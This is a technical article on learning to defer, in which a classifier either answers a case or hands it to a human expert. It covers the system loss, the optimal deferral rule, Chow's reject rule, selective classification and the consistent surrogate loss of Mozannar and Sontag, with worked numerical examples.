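# Learning to defer: dividing decisions between models and human experts

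## The choice between the model's answer and the expert's

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning that studies how to divide decisions between a trained model and an expert. For each case, such as a chest X-ray or a social network post, the system either returns the model's answer or defers, which means it hands the case to the expert and uses the expert's answer. The expert is usually a person, such as a radiologist or a content moderator, but can also be a larger and more expensive model. Researchers judge the system by the combined errors of the model and the expert, counting each one's errors only on the cases it decides.

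Content moderation already divided decisions between an algorithm and people when Mozannar and Sontag (2020) gave learning to defer its now standard form in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. Roughly, the algorithm filtered out posts that were easy to recognise as inappropriate, and human moderators screened the rest. Learning to defer is the problem of choosing well which cases to leave to the model and which to pass to the expert, given what is known about the strengths of each.

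### The set-up

The input $x$ is everything the model receives about a case, such as the pixels of an X-ray. The label $y$ is the true answer, one of $K$ classes. The model $h$ maps $x$ to a class, $h(x)$. The expert's prediction for the same case is $m$, which can differ from $y because experts make mistakes. The rejector $r$ maps $x$ to 0 or 1. The system uses the model's answer when $r(x)=0$ and defers to the expert when $r(x)=1$.

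Mozannar and Sontag define the system loss, in the version that counts plain errors, as

$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq y]\,\mathbf{1}[r(x)=0]+\mathbf{1}[m\neq y]\,\mathbf{1}[r(x)=1]\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all cases. Each case therefore has a loss of 1 if the model or expert that decided it was wrong and 0 if it was right, regardless of whether the other was wrong. Recent papers such as *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) still start from this formula. Mozannar and Sontag also allow other penalties in place of the two error terms, such as a charge for the expert's time or a heavier penalty for a missed disease.

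The expert may have more information than $x$. Papers usually write $z$ for the information available to the expert, which can include a conversation with the patient or a record that privacy rules keep out of the model's data. Neither the model nor the rejector has access to $z$, so the rejector must estimate from $x$ alone whether the expert's extra information is likely to help.

Training such a system requires records of $x$, $y$ and $m$ for each case. In the X-ray example from *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023), $y$ could be the consensus of three or more radiologists, while $m$ is the reading of a single radiologist who took no part in that consensus. The two are easy to confuse when both come from people. If a hospital took the single radiologist's reading as the truth, the expert would appear infallible and the system would learn to defer every case. The records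 do not include the information $z$. For the loss above, all we need to know about $m$ is whether it matched $y$.

### The optimal rule

Suppose one knew all the relevant probabilities. For a given input $x$, the expected loss is

$$(1-r(x))\,P(h(x)\neq y\mid x)+r(x)\,P(m\neq y\mid x).$$

Nothing in this expression ties one input to another, so one can minimise it separately at each $x$. The model matters only where the system does not defer, and there the best it can do is to answer with the most probable class, $h^*(x)=\arg\max_k P(y=k\mid x)$. That answer is right with probability $\max_k P(y=k\mid x)$. The rejector then chooses the party with the smaller chance of error:

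$$r^*(x)=1\quad\text{exactly when}\quad P(m=y\mid x)\;\geq\;\max_k P(y=k\mid x).$$

The rule is to defer when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right at $x$. At a tie, both choices give the same loss.

Often the model already exists and will not be retrained. The rule then has the same form, but with the actual model's probability of being right, $P(h(x)=y\mid x)$, on the right-hand side. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive it for cascades, in which a model that needs less compute runs first and one that needs more takes over some of the inputs. If each call to the second model carries a penalty $c$, the system should defer when the gain in the probability of a correct answer exceeds $c$. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) extends the same principle to losses in general, so that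 the system defers when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than a threshold. Jitkrittum and colleagues also show that, when deferral carries no penalty, sending a case to the wrong party lowers the probability of a correct answer by exactly the gap between the two parties' probabilities of being right. Routing errors therefore do little harm where the model and expert are nearly equal.

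The rule has a consequence that is not obvious at first. Suppose the expert's prediction carries no information about $y$ beyond what $x$ already contains. Then

$$P(m=y\mid x)=\sum_k P(m=k\mid x)\,P(y=k\mid x)\;\leq\;\max_k P(y=k\mid x),$$

because an average cannot exceed the largest of the values that enter it. Such an expert can at most draw level with the best possible model. Deferral can still pay, since real models fall short of that ideal when data are scarce or the class of models is too simple. With unlimited data and a perfect model, though, only an expert with information of their own could add anything.

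Medical experts plausibly have such information. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) gives the example of emergency room triage, where staff deciding which patients need immediate care may use information that is missing from the algorithm's data. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) proposes a statistical test of whether a forecaster has expertise that no algorithm could replace using the recorded data, and applies it to emergency physicians assessing patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. It favours having experts work with an algorithm even where the algorithm performs much better on average. This supports the premise of deferral, but leaves open whether a rejector, limited to $x$, can identify the patients for whom the physician's extra information matters.

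### A worked example

Take an invented workload with three types of case. The input $x$ reveals the type and nothing else of use.

| Case type | Share of cases | Model right | Expert right | Expert minus model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 95% | 90% | −5 points |
| B | 30% | 80% | 95% | +15 points |
| C | 20% | 60% | 62% | +2 points |

The accuracy of the model alone is the weighted average of its column:

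$$0.50\times0.95+0.30\times0.80+0.20\times0.60=0.835.$$

The same sum for the expert gives 0.859. Anyone who had to choose one of them for all cases would choose the expert. The optimal rule instead keeps A with the model and defers B and C:

$$0.50\times0.95+0.30\times0.95+0.20\times0.62=0.884.$$

The system scores 88.4%, against 83.5% for the model and 85.9% for the expert. This is complementarity: together they do better than either alone.

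The system gains 4.9 points over the model, 4.5 from type B and only 0.4 from type C. The model is least reliable on type C, so a rule based only on the model's confidence would send those cases to the expert first, even though the expert is hardly better at them. The order does not matter when the expert's time is unlimited, because both types go to the expert anyway, but it matters a great deal once the expert cannot take half of all cases.

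Even without such a limit, a rule based only on the model's confidence can defer the wrong cases. If the expert's accuracy on C were 55% instead of 62%, with everything else unchanged, the optimal rule would defer only B and score 88.0%. No cut-off on the model's confidence can do this, because any cut-off high enough to defer B, where the model's confidence is 80%, also defers C, where it is 60%. The best cut-off would defer both types and score 87.0%.

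The 88.4% ceiling applies only to a rejector that can distinguish nothing beyond the case type. If the model and the expert erred independently within each type, at least one of them would be right on 96.4% of cases. To reach that figure, a rejector would have to pick the right one whenever the other was wrong, which amounts to knowing the label. A rejector with richer inputs may close some of the gap by splitting type C into cases the model handles well and cases the expert handles well.

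### When the model's confidence is enough

Jitkrittum and colleagues show that a simple confidence threshold works as well as a rule that also considers the expert's accuracy when ranking cases by the model's probability of being right gives the same order as ranking them by the model's advantage over the expert. This condition holds if the expert is equally accurate on all inputs. It fails in the table, where the model's probability of being right is lowest on C but its disadvantage is greatest on B. It also generally fails when the expert is a specialist who is excellent on some inputs and poor on others. Random label errors cause a different problem. Where the recorded label is close to arbitrary, the model's confidence is low, but the expert is no more likely to match the label, so deferring takes the expert's time without improving accuracy.

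*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017), which introduced the name "learning to defer", illustrates the same point with skin cancer. A model is poor at recognising melanomas that lack pigment, and a rule based on confidence passes those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the system does better to let the model answer despite its low confidence. For diseases that the doctor knows well, the system can do better to defer even when the model is confident.

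The clearest real case is the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) measured an error rate of roughly 5.5% for doctors and 4% for their algorithm. The doctors still had the lower probability of error on about 5% of the images, and dividing the work reduced the error rate to roughly 3.5%, lower than if the algorithm had graded every image. Assigning each image to the better grader accounts for only part of that gain, because doctors relieved of the easy images could also put more effort into the others, and several of them could grade the same photograph.

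Their comparison of routing rules bears more directly on which signal to use. One rule used only the algorithm's uncertainty. The other used two additional networks to predict the doctors' errors and the algorithm's errors, and ranked images by the difference between the two predictions. Both rules beat full automation and full human grading, but the second did better. It also isolated a larger set of images on which the algorithm made no errors, 44% of the total against 35%. So in this data the model's uncertainty was a useful guide for routing, and the expert's expected error added some information.

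### From the rule to a training method

In practice, nobody knows the probabilities in the optimal rule, so a training method must find $h$ and $r$ from records. The usual method is gradient descent, which computes how the loss changes with each parameter of the model and then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. This doesn't work on the system loss, because a tiny change in the parameters normally changes no answer and no deferral decision, so the loss stays flat. At the rare points where a decision does change, the loss jumps. *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, a survey by Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2026), therefore describes the problem as neither continuous nor differentiable. The problem is also hard for other search methods in general. Mozannar and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, finding a good pair is computationally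 intractable even when both $h$ and $r$ are simple linear rules and a pair with zero error exists.

A surrogate loss is a smooth function that one minimises in place of the error count. For ordinary classification, the most common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true class. If there are two classes and that probability rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the error count drops from 1 to 0, while cross-entropy falls only from 0.713 to 0.673. Cross-entropy also falls as the probability rises near 0.30 or 0.70, where the error count doesn't change. A surrogate for deferral must also account for the rejector and the expert's record.

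*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) asks whether a low surrogate loss guarantees a low system loss. The most basic guarantee of this kind is Bayes-consistency. A surrogate is Bayes-consistent if, with unlimited data and no restriction on the choice of functions, the model and rejector that minimise it also minimise the system loss.

Some surrogates that look reasonable are not consistent. Mozannar and Sontag examined one that extends the approach of Madras and colleagues to many classes. They found that its ideal rejector compares the expert's probability of error with the entropy of the model's class probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. If the model gives two classes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, it errs with probability 0.2, but the entropy is about 0.50. The model should therefore answer when the expert errs 30% of the time, but this surrogate leads the system to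 defer, and more data would not fix the problem. Mozannar and Sontag's own surrogate, proved consistent in 2020, was the first consistent one for many classes. However, consistency guarantees nothing about the restricted model classes that people train in practice.

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that of the answers it gives an 80% chance of being right, 80% are right. A system that applies the optimal rule by estimating two probabilities and comparing them needs both estimates to be accurate. In the worked example, suppose the model reported 97% confidence on type B, where it is right only 80% of the time. The system would then keep B because 97% is higher than the expert's 95%, and its accuracy would fall from 88.4% to 83.9%. Raghu and colleagues had this problem with their retina network. Its raw output ranked the images well enough for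 diagnosis, which required only a ranking, but was too poorly calibrated to compare with the doctors' error rates, so they had to construct a separate estimate.

Coverage is the share of cases that the model answers itself, or one minus the deferral rate. In the example it is 50%. Papers often report coverage together with the model's accuracy on the cases it keeps, here 95%, and the expert's accuracy on the deferred ones, here 81.8%. The expert's accuracy on deferred cases is below their overall 85.9% because the system gives the easy cases to the model.

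### Deferral and advice

In many systems that combine people and models, a person sees the model's answer and makes the final decision on every case. Punzi and colleagues call this human oversight. In their formal description, the person weighs the input, the model's prediction and their own expertise before accepting or rejecting the prediction. By contrast, under deferral a rejector assigns each case to either the model or a human expert, and whichever is chosen decides alone.

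The case for deferral rests partly on how people respond to advice. Mozannar and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people relied too heavily on a model's second opinion when it was wrong, and note that such arrangements seldom beat both the person alone and the model alone. Deferral removes that influence and spares the expert any work on the cases the model keeps, but it also means that no person looks at those cases. A physician who reviewed every answer could overrule a confident mistake because of something in $z$, while a rejector that uses only $x$ could not. Predictions $m$ that experts made unaided measure their unaided accuracy, which may differ from their accuracy when they can see the model's answer.

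## 1957 to 2019: from refusing to answer to deferring to an expert

Learning to defer grew out of an older problem, in which a classifier may refuse to answer but the theory does not cover who handles the refused cases. One of the earliest studies, Chow's *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), concerned machines that read printed characters. Worn print and electrical noise distort the signal, leaving some characters too ambiguous to identify. Chow treated each reading as a statistical decision, assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest expected total weight.

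### Chow's rule

Highleyman (1962) used the simple weights that are now usual: a correct answer costs nothing, a refusal has a fixed cost, and every error has the same, higher cost. Let an error cost 1 and a refusal $c$. The best answer for an input $x$ is again the most probable class, at an expected cost of $1-\max_k P(y=k\mid x)$. Refusing costs $c$ whatever the input. The system should therefore refuse when

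$$\max_k P(y=k\mid x)\;\leq\;1-c.$$

Suppose a smudged character is an 8 with probability 0.70, a 3 with probability 0.20 and a 6 with probability 0.10. Answering "8" has an expected loss of 0.30. If the loss from a refusal, $c$, is 0.20, the threshold is 0.80 and the system should refuse. If $c$ is 0.40, the threshold falls to 0.60 and the system should answer. With two classes, the higher probability is always at least 0.5, so the system should never refuse when $c$ exceeds 0.5.

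Chow assumed that the style of the characters and the statistics of the noise were known. A trained classifier only estimates the class probabilities, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when these estimates contain errors. That paper proposed using a separate threshold for each class instead.

### Selective classification

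The cost $c$ is often hard to state. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving system that hands control back to the driver, where it is unclear what cost to assign. Chow had already proposed a criterion that doesn't require $c$, the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. It leads to the same kind of threshold. Lowering $c$ slightly makes the system also refuse cases whose probability of error is just below the old $c$, so each extra refusal removes about $c$ errors on average. One can keep lowering $c$ until the system refuses the desired share of cases.

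El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, introduced the term "selective classification" for this family of methods. They describe a classifier by its coverage $\phi$ and its selective risk $R$, the error rate on the cases it answers. If $r(x)=1$ now means a refusal, then

$$\phi=P(r(x)=0),\qquad R=P(h(x)\neq y\mid r(x)=0).$$

The risk-coverage curve shows the risk at each level of coverage. In the invented workload of the previous section, a system that answers only type A has 50% coverage and 5% risk. Adding type B raises coverage to 80% and risk to 10.6%, and answering everything raises risk to 16.5%.

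A user can choose a point on the curve by fixing the coverage, or by fixing the risk and maximizing the coverage. El-Yaniv and Wiener give the example of limiting the error rate to 2%. Franc and Prusa showed in 2019 that fixing the risk leads to a rule of the same form as Chow's, as *Learning to predict with a guaranteed error* explains. The only difference is that the system may have to choose at random whether to answer cases exactly at the threshold. In the example with types A and B, the system would hold the risk at 8% by answering all type A cases and a random five-twelfths of type B cases, for a coverage of 62.5%.

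El-Yaniv and Wiener studied the strictest requirement, that the system make no errors when it answers. They assumed that some function in a known class labels every case correctly. Their system answers only where all the functions in that class that fit the training data agree. If the class is finite, the share of refusals shrinks in proportion to $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of training examples. But with linear classifiers, some distributions of inputs force any system that guarantees zero error to refuse every case.

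Geifman and El-Yaniv accepted a small error rate instead and started from a finished neural network. Their method ranks a labelled sample by the network's confidence, usually its highest class probability, and searches for a threshold that keeps the error rate on answered cases below a target. Since only the ranking matters, the confidence need not be calibrated. To allow for chance, the method computes an upper bound $b$ on the true error rate. If the network makes $k$ errors on $n$ answered cases, $b$ solves

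$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,b^{\,j}(1-b)^{n-j}=\delta.$$

If the true error rate were above $b$, the probability of seeing so few errors would be below $\delta$. For example, with no errors in 1,000 answered cases and $\delta=0.001$, the bound is 0.69%. The search tries about $\log_2 m$ thresholds on a sample of $m$ cases, so the method divides $\delta$ by that number to ensure that all the bounds hold at once with probability at least $1-\delta$.

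They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that classified 93.5% of the validation images correctly. For a target of 1% error, the system answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. For a target of 5%, it answered 96.0% and got 4.9% of those wrong. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, it guaranteed an error rate of 2% while answering almost 60% of the images, counting an answer as correct if the true class was among the network's five best guesses.

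These guarantees hold for new cases from the same distribution as the sample, and only for the cases the system answers. At the 1% target, somebody still has to classify the 21.4% of CIFAR-10 images that the system refuses. Selective risk excludes mistakes on those images, so a selective classifier can meet its target while the full process, including the person who takes over, performs badly.

### A separate rejector

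Thresholding a model's confidence has another limitation, even when the penalty for refusing is fixed. Chow's rule uses the true class probabilities, but a model restricted to a certain form may be confident on inputs it should refuse. In 2016, Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri illustrated this in *Learning with Rejection* with inputs on a line. The best linear classifier switches classes at one point, and its confidence grows with distance from there. The inputs it should refuse all lie on one side of that point and extend to where its confidence is greatest. A confidence threshold refuses a band centred on the switching point, so it cannot single out those inputs.

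Their answer was to learn two functions. The predictor $h(x)$ gives the class by its sign, with labels $y=\pm1$, and a separate score $a(x)$ decides whether the system answers, which it does when $a(x)>0$. Each function can come from its own class, so the rejector may use features that the predictor does not. The loss to minimise is 1 for a wrong answer and $c$ for a refusal. As this loss jumps in the same way as the system loss, they replaced it with a convex surrogate:

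$$\max\left\{1+\tfrac12\big(a(x)-y\,h(x)\big),\;\; c\left(1-\frac{a(x)}{1-2c}\right),\;\;0\right\}.$$

The first term is large when the system is inclined to answer and $h(x)$ has the wrong sign, and the second grows as the system becomes more inclined to refuse. At $c=0.25$, with the functions that minimise its expected value, the surrogate is 2.5 for a wrong answer, 0.625 for a refusal and 0 for a correct answer. These values are 2.5 times the original costs, so they preserve the trade-off between errors and refusals. Cortes and colleagues proved that this surrogate is Bayes-consistent for two classes, and that the excess of the true loss over its minimum is at most $1/((1-c)(1-2c))$ times the excess of the surrogate, a factor of about 2.7 at $c=0.25$.

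Cortes and colleagues compared their method with an established confidence-based algorithm on seven public data sets. At $c=0.25$, their method had a lower average loss on six of them, and the improvement was statistically significant on five. On a data set for recognising skin in images, the loss fell from 0.158 to 0.043. The new method refused fewer cases there, 5.2% against 9.3%, and still reduced the error rate on the rest from 13.5% to 3.0%. The older method still did worse when its threshold was changed so that both refused the same share of cases. The new method did slightly worse on a data set about liver disorders, where it refused 98% of cases. Cortes and colleagues described a limit on the share of refusals as a natural extension that would require new algorithms.

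The extension to many classes turned out to be difficult. Ni, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *On the Calibration of Multiclass Classification with Rejection*, analysed several natural versions. One gives each class $k$ a score $g_k(x)$ and uses the surrogate

$$\sum_{k\neq y}e^{-\alpha\,(g_y(x)-g_k(x)-a(x))}+c\,e^{-\beta\,a(x)},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants that one must choose in advance. Write $p_k$ for $P(y=k\mid x)$. If one minimises the expected surrogate at a given $x$, the resulting system refuses when

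$$\Big(\sum_k\sqrt{p_k}\Big)^2-1\;>\;\frac{c\,\beta}{\alpha}.$$

Chow's rule depends only on the largest $p_k$, while the left-hand side depends on all of them. With two classes this difference doesn't matter, because the larger probability determines the smaller, and a suitable ratio $\beta/\alpha$ reproduces Chow's rule exactly. With three classes and $c=0.2$, the system should switch between answering and refusing when the largest probability is 0.8. This requires a ratio of 4 if the other 0.2 belongs to a single class, but about 6.66 if the other two classes share it equally.

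No single ratio can satisfy both conditions, and more data would not correct the resulting mistakes. At a ratio of 4, the system refuses an input with probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, although answering has an expected cost of only 0.10. At 6.66, it answers even when two classes have a probability of 0.5 each.

Ni and colleagues proved similar failures for logistic losses, but explicitly left open whether every surrogate for a separate predictor and rejector must fail. For practical use, they favoured the older approach of training a classifier with cross-entropy and then applying Chow's rule to its estimated probabilities. This approach is consistent for any number of classes, did better in their experiments, and needs no retraining when $c$ changes. Another way to handle many classes is to treat refusal as an extra class with its own score, and refuse when that score is the highest. Mao,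 Mohri and Zhong (2023) treat this as a separate formulation from the one with a predictor and a rejector.

### The expert's error in place of a fixed cost

In all of this work, the penalty for refusing is the same whoever receives the case. Madras and colleagues replaced that penalty with the loss of the decision-maker who takes over. They proved that refusing and deferring are the same problem when this loss is the same on every case. Likewise, the optimal deferral rule of the previous section reduces to Chow's if the expert errs with probability $c$ on every input. Cortes and colleagues had already allowed the penalty to vary with $x$ in their definitions, but in learning to defer nobody sets the expert's error rate in advance, so the system has to learn it from the expert's past decisions.

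Their training method borrows from the mixture of experts, an architecture of the early 1990s in which a gate divides the inputs among several networks and trains together with them. Here the gate chooses between one trainable model and one fixed decision-maker. For two classes, let $f(x)$ be the model's probability that $y=1$, $m$ the expert's probability for the same event, and $\pi(x)$ the probability of deferring. The loss is

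$$\sum_i\Big[(1-\pi(x_i))\,\ell(y_i,f(x_i))+\pi(x_i)\,\ell(y_i,m_i)\Big],$$

where $\ell$ is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label. If the model gives the true label a probability of 0.6 and the expert gives it 0.9, the two losses are 0.51 and 0.11, and training pushes $\pi$ up for similar inputs. Cases with a high $\pi$ also count for less in the model's own training, which lets the model concentrate on the cases it will keep. In practice, Madras and colleagues drew a random decision to defer or answer for each training case and used a smooth approximation to pass gradients through the draw. The finished system defers when $\pi(x)$ exceeds 0.5.

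Fairness was a central motive. If a doctor's decisions are biased against some group of patients, a less biased model should defer that group's cases less often. Madras and colleagues therefore penalized differences between two groups in the false positive and false negative rates of the whole system, including the expert's decisions.

They tested the method on two data sets. COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants, and the task was to predict reoffending without discriminating by race. Heritage Health contains insurance records, and the task was to predict whether patients had a positive score on an index of serious illness without discriminating by age. Because real experts' decisions were hard to obtain, they simulated the experts with neural networks that had information the model lacked. On COMPAS, the simulated expert erred on 24% of cases and the baseline model on 29%. On Heritage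 Health, the figures were 16% and 21%.

With these accurate experts, learning to defer gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than a system with a fixed penalty for refusing. It kept this advantage with an expert trained to be unfair, partly by deferring at different rates for the two groups. Madras and colleagues made a third expert unreliable on some people by reversing 30% of its answers for younger defendants, or for male patients. This expert was less accurate overall than the model, but the best combined systems were more accurate than either, and they deferred more often where the expert was reliable. On COMPAS, roughly the first 40% of deferrals improved accuracy.

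The simulation probably makes the method look better than it would in practice. On COMPAS, the simulated expert was told whether the defendant had gone on to reoffend violently, which reveals the correct answer for everyone who did. No judge has that information when deciding on bail. The experiments show that the system can learn where an expert is reliable when that depends on something as simple as age or sex, but human strengths may be harder to detect from the recorded data. Madras and colleagues also gave no proof that minimising their loss leads to the best system, and the extension of that loss to many classes is the inconsistent surrogate mentioned in the previous section.

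### Predicting the doctor's errors

Raghu and colleagues worked with real doctors and left the diagnostic model as it was. They framed the problem as one of allocating effort. Let $g(x)$ be the algorithm's expected error on an image and $f(x,k)$ the error of human graders who spend $k$ units of effort on it, for example $k$ separate gradings. Given a total budget $B$, one chooses a set $S$ of images to automate and the effort $k_x$ for each of the others so as to minimise

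$$\sum_{x\in S}g(x)+\sum_{x\notin S}f(x,k_x)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_{x\notin S}k_x\leq B.$$

Freeing doctors' time can reduce errors on the images they still grade. If the budget allows one grading per image and the algorithm takes two thirds of the images, each remaining image can be graded by three doctors. If each doctor erred independently on 20% of those images, the majority would be wrong on 10.4%. Real doctors tend to find the same images difficult, so the actual gain is likely to be smaller.

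The two error-predicting networks from the previous section supplied the estimates for new images. The training images had only one to three gradings each and no verified diagnosis, so the networks learned to predict disagreement as a proxy for error. One predicted whether doctors would disagree with each other about an image, and the other predicted whether the diagnostic network would disagree with the doctors. Raghu and colleagues had the algorithm grade the images where its predicted advantage was greatest and divided the human gradings equally among the rest. The test images had a much better reference diagnosis, which several doctors had agreed on after discussion.

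The method lowers the overall error rate, and it can also accommodate people who regard a machine's error as much worse than a doctor's, by multiplying the algorithm's errors in the formula by a large penalty. The algorithm made no errors on the 44% of images ranked as safest for it, so even a very large penalty would leave those images with the algorithm. However, that share comes from the test data, without the kind of guarantee for new patients that Geifman and El-Yaniv provide.

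Raghu and colleagues also ranked the images by the actual difference between the doctors' and the algorithm's errors, which can be computed only when the correct diagnosis is known. This gave much better results than ranking by the predicted difference. They concluded that better triage might improve performance more than further small gains in diagnostic accuracy. No rejector can close the whole gap, because none has the diagnosis in advance. Part of the gap may also come from using disagreement between doctors as a stand-in for error, which misses every image on which the doctors agree and are all wrong.

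The diagnostic network had learned from all the images, including those the system would later give to doctors. A network of limited size might do better to neglect those images and specialise in the rest. Mozannar and Sontag later constructed an example in which training the model and rejector separately fails for this reason. By 2019, Madras and colleagues had a way to train them together, but no one had proved, for any loss that handles many classes, that joint training would find the best division of work.

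## 2020: the first consistent loss for many classes

Ni and colleagues had failed to find a consistent surrogate for many classes when the predictor and the rejector are separate functions. In a paper for the ICML machine learning conference in July 2020, Mozannar and Sontag avoided this problem by giving deferral its own score, which is compared directly with the class scores.

### Deferral as an extra class

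For each case, the system can answer with one of the $K$ classes or defer, written $\perp$, so it has $K+1$ options. The training records determine each option's cost. Answering with class $i$ costs 0 if $i=y$ and 1 otherwise, while deferring costs 0 if $m=y$ and 1 otherwise. If an X-ray shows pneumonia and the radiologist missed it, answering "pneumonia" costs 0, while answering "no pneumonia" or deferring costs 1. Learning to choose among options whose costs vary from case to case is called cost-sensitive learning. Here the average cost of the chosen options equals the system loss.

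A network computes a score $g_i(x)$ for each option, and the system takes the option with the highest score. For training, the softmax function turns the scores into positive outputs that sum to 1:

$$s_i(x)=\frac{e^{g_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{g_j(x)}}.$$

For arbitrary costs $c(i)$, Mozannar and Sontag proposed the surrogate

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K+1}\Big(\max_j c(j)-c(i)\Big)\log s_i(x).$$

The weight of each option is the amount it saves compared with the most expensive one. When the costs are plain errors, the highest cost is always 1, because at least one class is wrong. The true class therefore has weight 1, the other classes have weight 0, and deferral has weight 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not. This leaves

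$$L_{CE}=-\log s_y(x)-\mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\log s_\perp(x).$$

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on the true label. The second is cross-entropy on the deferral class and applies only when the expert was right. Using the loss requires adding one output to an existing network and changing a few lines of training code.

Suppose the network gives the true class an output of 0.6 and deferral 0.3. If the expert was wrong, the loss is 0.51, and training raises the output of the true class. If the expert was right, the loss is 1.71, and training pushes both outputs up. Their sum can't exceed 1, so the lowest possible loss in this case is 1.39, reached when each output is 0.5.

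### Deriving the minimiser

Write $\eta_k$ for $P(y=k\mid x)$ and $p$ for $P(m=y\mid x)$, the expert's chance of being right. The expected loss at a given $x$ is

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\eta_k\log s_k-p\,\log s_\perp.$$

The weights in this expression add up to $1+p$. Its derivative with respect to the score $g_k$ is $(1+p)\,s_k-\eta_k$, and with respect to $g_\perp$ it is $(1+p)\,s_\perp-p$. Setting both to zero gives

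$$s_k=\frac{\eta_k}{1+p},\qquad s_\perp=\frac{p}{1+p}.$$

The expected loss is convex in the scores, so this point is the minimum. Dividing by $1+p$ doesn't change the order of the outputs, so the most probable class has the highest class output. The deferral output is at least as high exactly when $p\geq\max_k\eta_k$, which is the optimal rule.

Take three classes with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and an expert who is right with probability 0.8. Dividing by 1.8 gives outputs of 0.389, 0.111 and 0.056 for the classes and 0.444 for deferral. The system defers, and errs with probability 0.2 instead of 0.3. If the expert were right with probability only 0.6, the divisor would be 1.6, the first class would get 0.438 and deferral 0.375, and the system would answer. (Working back from the deferral output to $p$ itself is less reliable in practice, because trained networks often get it wrong.)

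The same construction handles the older problem of refusing at a fixed cost $c$. The weight on refusal becomes $1-c$, so the system refuses when $1-c\geq\max_k\eta_k$, which is Chow's rule for any number of classes. No single setting of the surrogate that Ni and colleagues analysed could produce this rule with three classes.

The general surrogate can also include a charge for the expert's time. If the charge is 0.15 per deferral, the surrogate leads the system to defer only when the expert's advantage is at least 0.15. In the example with $p=0.8$, the advantage is 0.10, so the system would now answer.

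### What the theorem guarantees

Mozannar and Sontag proved that $L_{CE}$ is Bayes-consistent. They chose the best outputs separately at each $x$, which assumes that the functions can take any values and are not restricted to linear rules or a network of a certain size. They also used the true probabilities, which amounts to having unlimited data, and assumed that training reaches the minimum. The expert who receives the cases must also behave like the one in the records.

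In the theorem, the loss is convex in the scores. With a linear model, it is also convex in the parameters, but a deep network's scores depend nonlinearly on its parameters, so gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the minimum. Mozannar and Sontag also showed that $L_{CE}$ is never smaller than the error it replaces if the logarithms are base 2. When the system makes a mistake, some other option has an output at least as high as the true class's, so the true class's output is at most 0.5 and the first term alone is at least 1.

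They also proved a bound for finite data with two classes. It limits how much worse the model and rejector that make the fewest errors on $n$ training records can be than the best pair in the same function classes. The bound depends on how flexible both function classes are and on how often the expert errs. It applies to minimising the error count directly, which is rarely feasible, and doesn't cover what people use in practice, a network trained with $L_{CE}$ on finite data.

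The theorem also gives no reason to prefer joint training because, as Mozannar and Sontag point out, the simpler method of Raghu and colleagues is consistent too. It compares separately trained estimates of the model's and the expert's chances of being right, which is the optimal rule when both estimates are perfect. Joint training can therefore have an advantage only when data or models are limited.

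### The case for training both together

Mozannar and Sontag constructed an example with two groups of cases, two classes and a model that can only draw a straight boundary. In the smaller group, a straight line separates the classes well. The larger group has two clusters. In one, only a complicated curve separates the classes, and in the other, the classes cannot be told apart using $x$ at all. The expert is right on the whole larger group, partly by using information that is not in $x$. Another straight line separates the two groups.

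A linear model trained without regard to the expert is fitted to both groups and will probably fit neither well. The best system defers the larger group to the expert and fits the model to the smaller one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the smaller group makes up 40% of cases, and that a line fitted to both groups is wrong on 30% of them, while a line fitted to the smaller group alone is wrong on 5%. If the rejector sends every case from the larger group to the expert, the system error is 12% with the first line and 2% with the second. A rejector added afterwards can recover the difference only by sending the smaller group to the expert as well.

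However, $L_{CE}$ does not by itself make the model ignore the larger group. Its first term still penalises a poor fit to the true label when the expert was right. Mozannar and Sontag therefore introduced a weight $\alpha\geq0$ on that term for cases the expert gets right:

$$L^{\alpha}_{CE}=-\big(\alpha\,\mathbf{1}[m=y]+\mathbf{1}[m\neq y]\big)\log s_y(x)-\mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\log s_\perp(x).$$

At $\alpha=1$ this is the original loss. Smaller values put less weight on fitting cases that the expert already gets right, and at $\alpha=0$ the model learns labels only from the expert's mistakes.

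The loss is no longer consistent when $\alpha$ differs from 1. In the earlier example, the class probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the expert is right with probability 0.6 whatever the true class. At $\alpha=0$, the weight on the first class falls from 0.7 to $0.7\times0.4=0.28$, while the weight on deferral stays at 0.6, so the system defers even though the model is more likely to be right. With $\alpha$ above 1, the system can instead keep cases that the expert would decide better.

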